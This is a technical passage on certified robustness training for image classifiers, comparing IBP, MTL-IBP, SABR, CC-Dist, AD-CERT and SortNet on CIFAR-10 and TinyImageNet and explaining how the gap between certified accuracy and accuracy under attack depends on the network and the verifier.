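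Requiring IBP to be exact severely restricts the network. In a two-layer linear network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zero weights, the overall effect of each input on each output has a sign, which makes 100 signs in total. The developer can choose only 19 of them freely if IBP is to be exact.

In experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training brought the tightness ratio close to 1, while training methods without IBP barely raised it. Methods that apply IBP less strictly raised the ratio less than full IBP training did, and their networks performed better. Robustness evidently does not require bounds as tight as those from full IBP training.

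### Unsound bounds in training

The leading methods since 2023 therefore keep IBP but reduce its influence. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP, whose loss is

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from IBP bounds),

with α between 0 and 1. For the image in the first table, α = 0.01 gives 0.99 × 0.26 + 0.01 × 1.31, or about 0.27. The true worst-case loss is 0.31, so this number is not an upper bound and proves nothing about the network. A related method, SABR, applies IBP only to a small box around a point found by an attack, and ignores the rest of the region.

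De Palma and colleagues found that being able to adjust the training loss continuously between the attack's value and the IBP value mattered more than how close the loss was to the true worst-case loss. The closest loss isn't necessarily the best one for training, though researchers had assumed it would be.

Unsound training does not invalidate the final certificate, because the certificate does not depend on how the weights were found. After training, a sound verifier computes new bounds for the fixed weights over the whole region around each test image. If the training loss was misleading, the verifier proves fewer images robust, but its proofs are still valid.

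However, certification takes more work. For the original MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast incomplete verification proved 51.35% of images robust, while a complete verifier using branch and bound proved 63.24%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so branch and bound added less than one percentage point.

### Accuracy in 2026

A developer can usually trade standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, for certified accuracy by changing settings such as α. Comparing methods at one setting each can therefore mislead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs, training 300 configurations per method and benchmark. They certified the best of the resulting networks using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

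The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows are from Kaulen and colleagues and use whichever of two published configurations has the higher certified accuracy. The others are from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
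|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

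CC-Dist and AD-CERT both use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT trains it to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has an architecture that limits how fast the output can change. This works well at 8/255 but poorly in the other two columns.

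The newer methods are clearly better than IBP at the small radii. At 8/255, the first four rows differ by less than a point of certified accuracy, and IBP, the oldest of these methods, has the highest of the four. The newer methods mainly improve standard accuracy at that radius.

Part of the progress reported earlier came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) had already found that recent methods have a much smaller advantage when older ones are tuned equally carefully. Its best result for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 was 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues improved these figures by almost 9 and 4 percentage points. Their better configurations often moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary.

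Small differences in the table mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, they found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by only 0.54 points at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues report a record for AD-CERT, but they compared it with an older MTL-IBP result of 27.73%, which better tuning raises to 30.67%. A classifier in the 2026 competition benchmark described earlier reached 66.04% at 2/255, slightly higher than any in the table.

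The figures also somewhat overestimate performance on new images, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the trade-offs were almost always worse.

Allowing more time for verification does little to distinguish the methods. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the set of best trade-offs unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

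### A gap belongs to a network and a verifier

A small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can mean that the verifier is tight, or that training made the network easy to verify. Melis and colleagues' comparison of AD-CERT networks with their teachers shows how large the second effect can be. Each network has the same architecture as its teacher, and they evaluated both with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and AutoAttack as the attack.

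| Benchmark | Network | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |

The "about 0" figure is based on only ten images per teacher. The verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, the true share of images it could prove robust could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even then, the teacher's gap at 8/255 would be about 16 points, compared with 0.85 points for the AD-CERT network.

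The AD-CERT network at 8/255 is nevertheless almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images, and the attack also succeeds against it on more images. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. A developer who chose by the size of the gap would get a guarantee for about 36% of images but lose correct answers on many others. On MNIST, the same choice lowers standard accuracy by only 0.58 points, so certified training does not always cause a large loss of accuracy.

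In the extreme case, a network that ignores its input and always answers "cat" has no gap. Even IBP can prove that its answer never changes, and its standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both 10%. Real certified networks are far from this extreme, but they do move toward simpler functions: *CTBench* found that fewer of their neurons are active.

The gap also depends on the verifier. Fast and complete verification of the same MTL-IBP network differ by 12 points. A published gap is therefore hard to interpret without the verifier's name, the training method and the network's standard accuracy, ideally alongside the standard accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.
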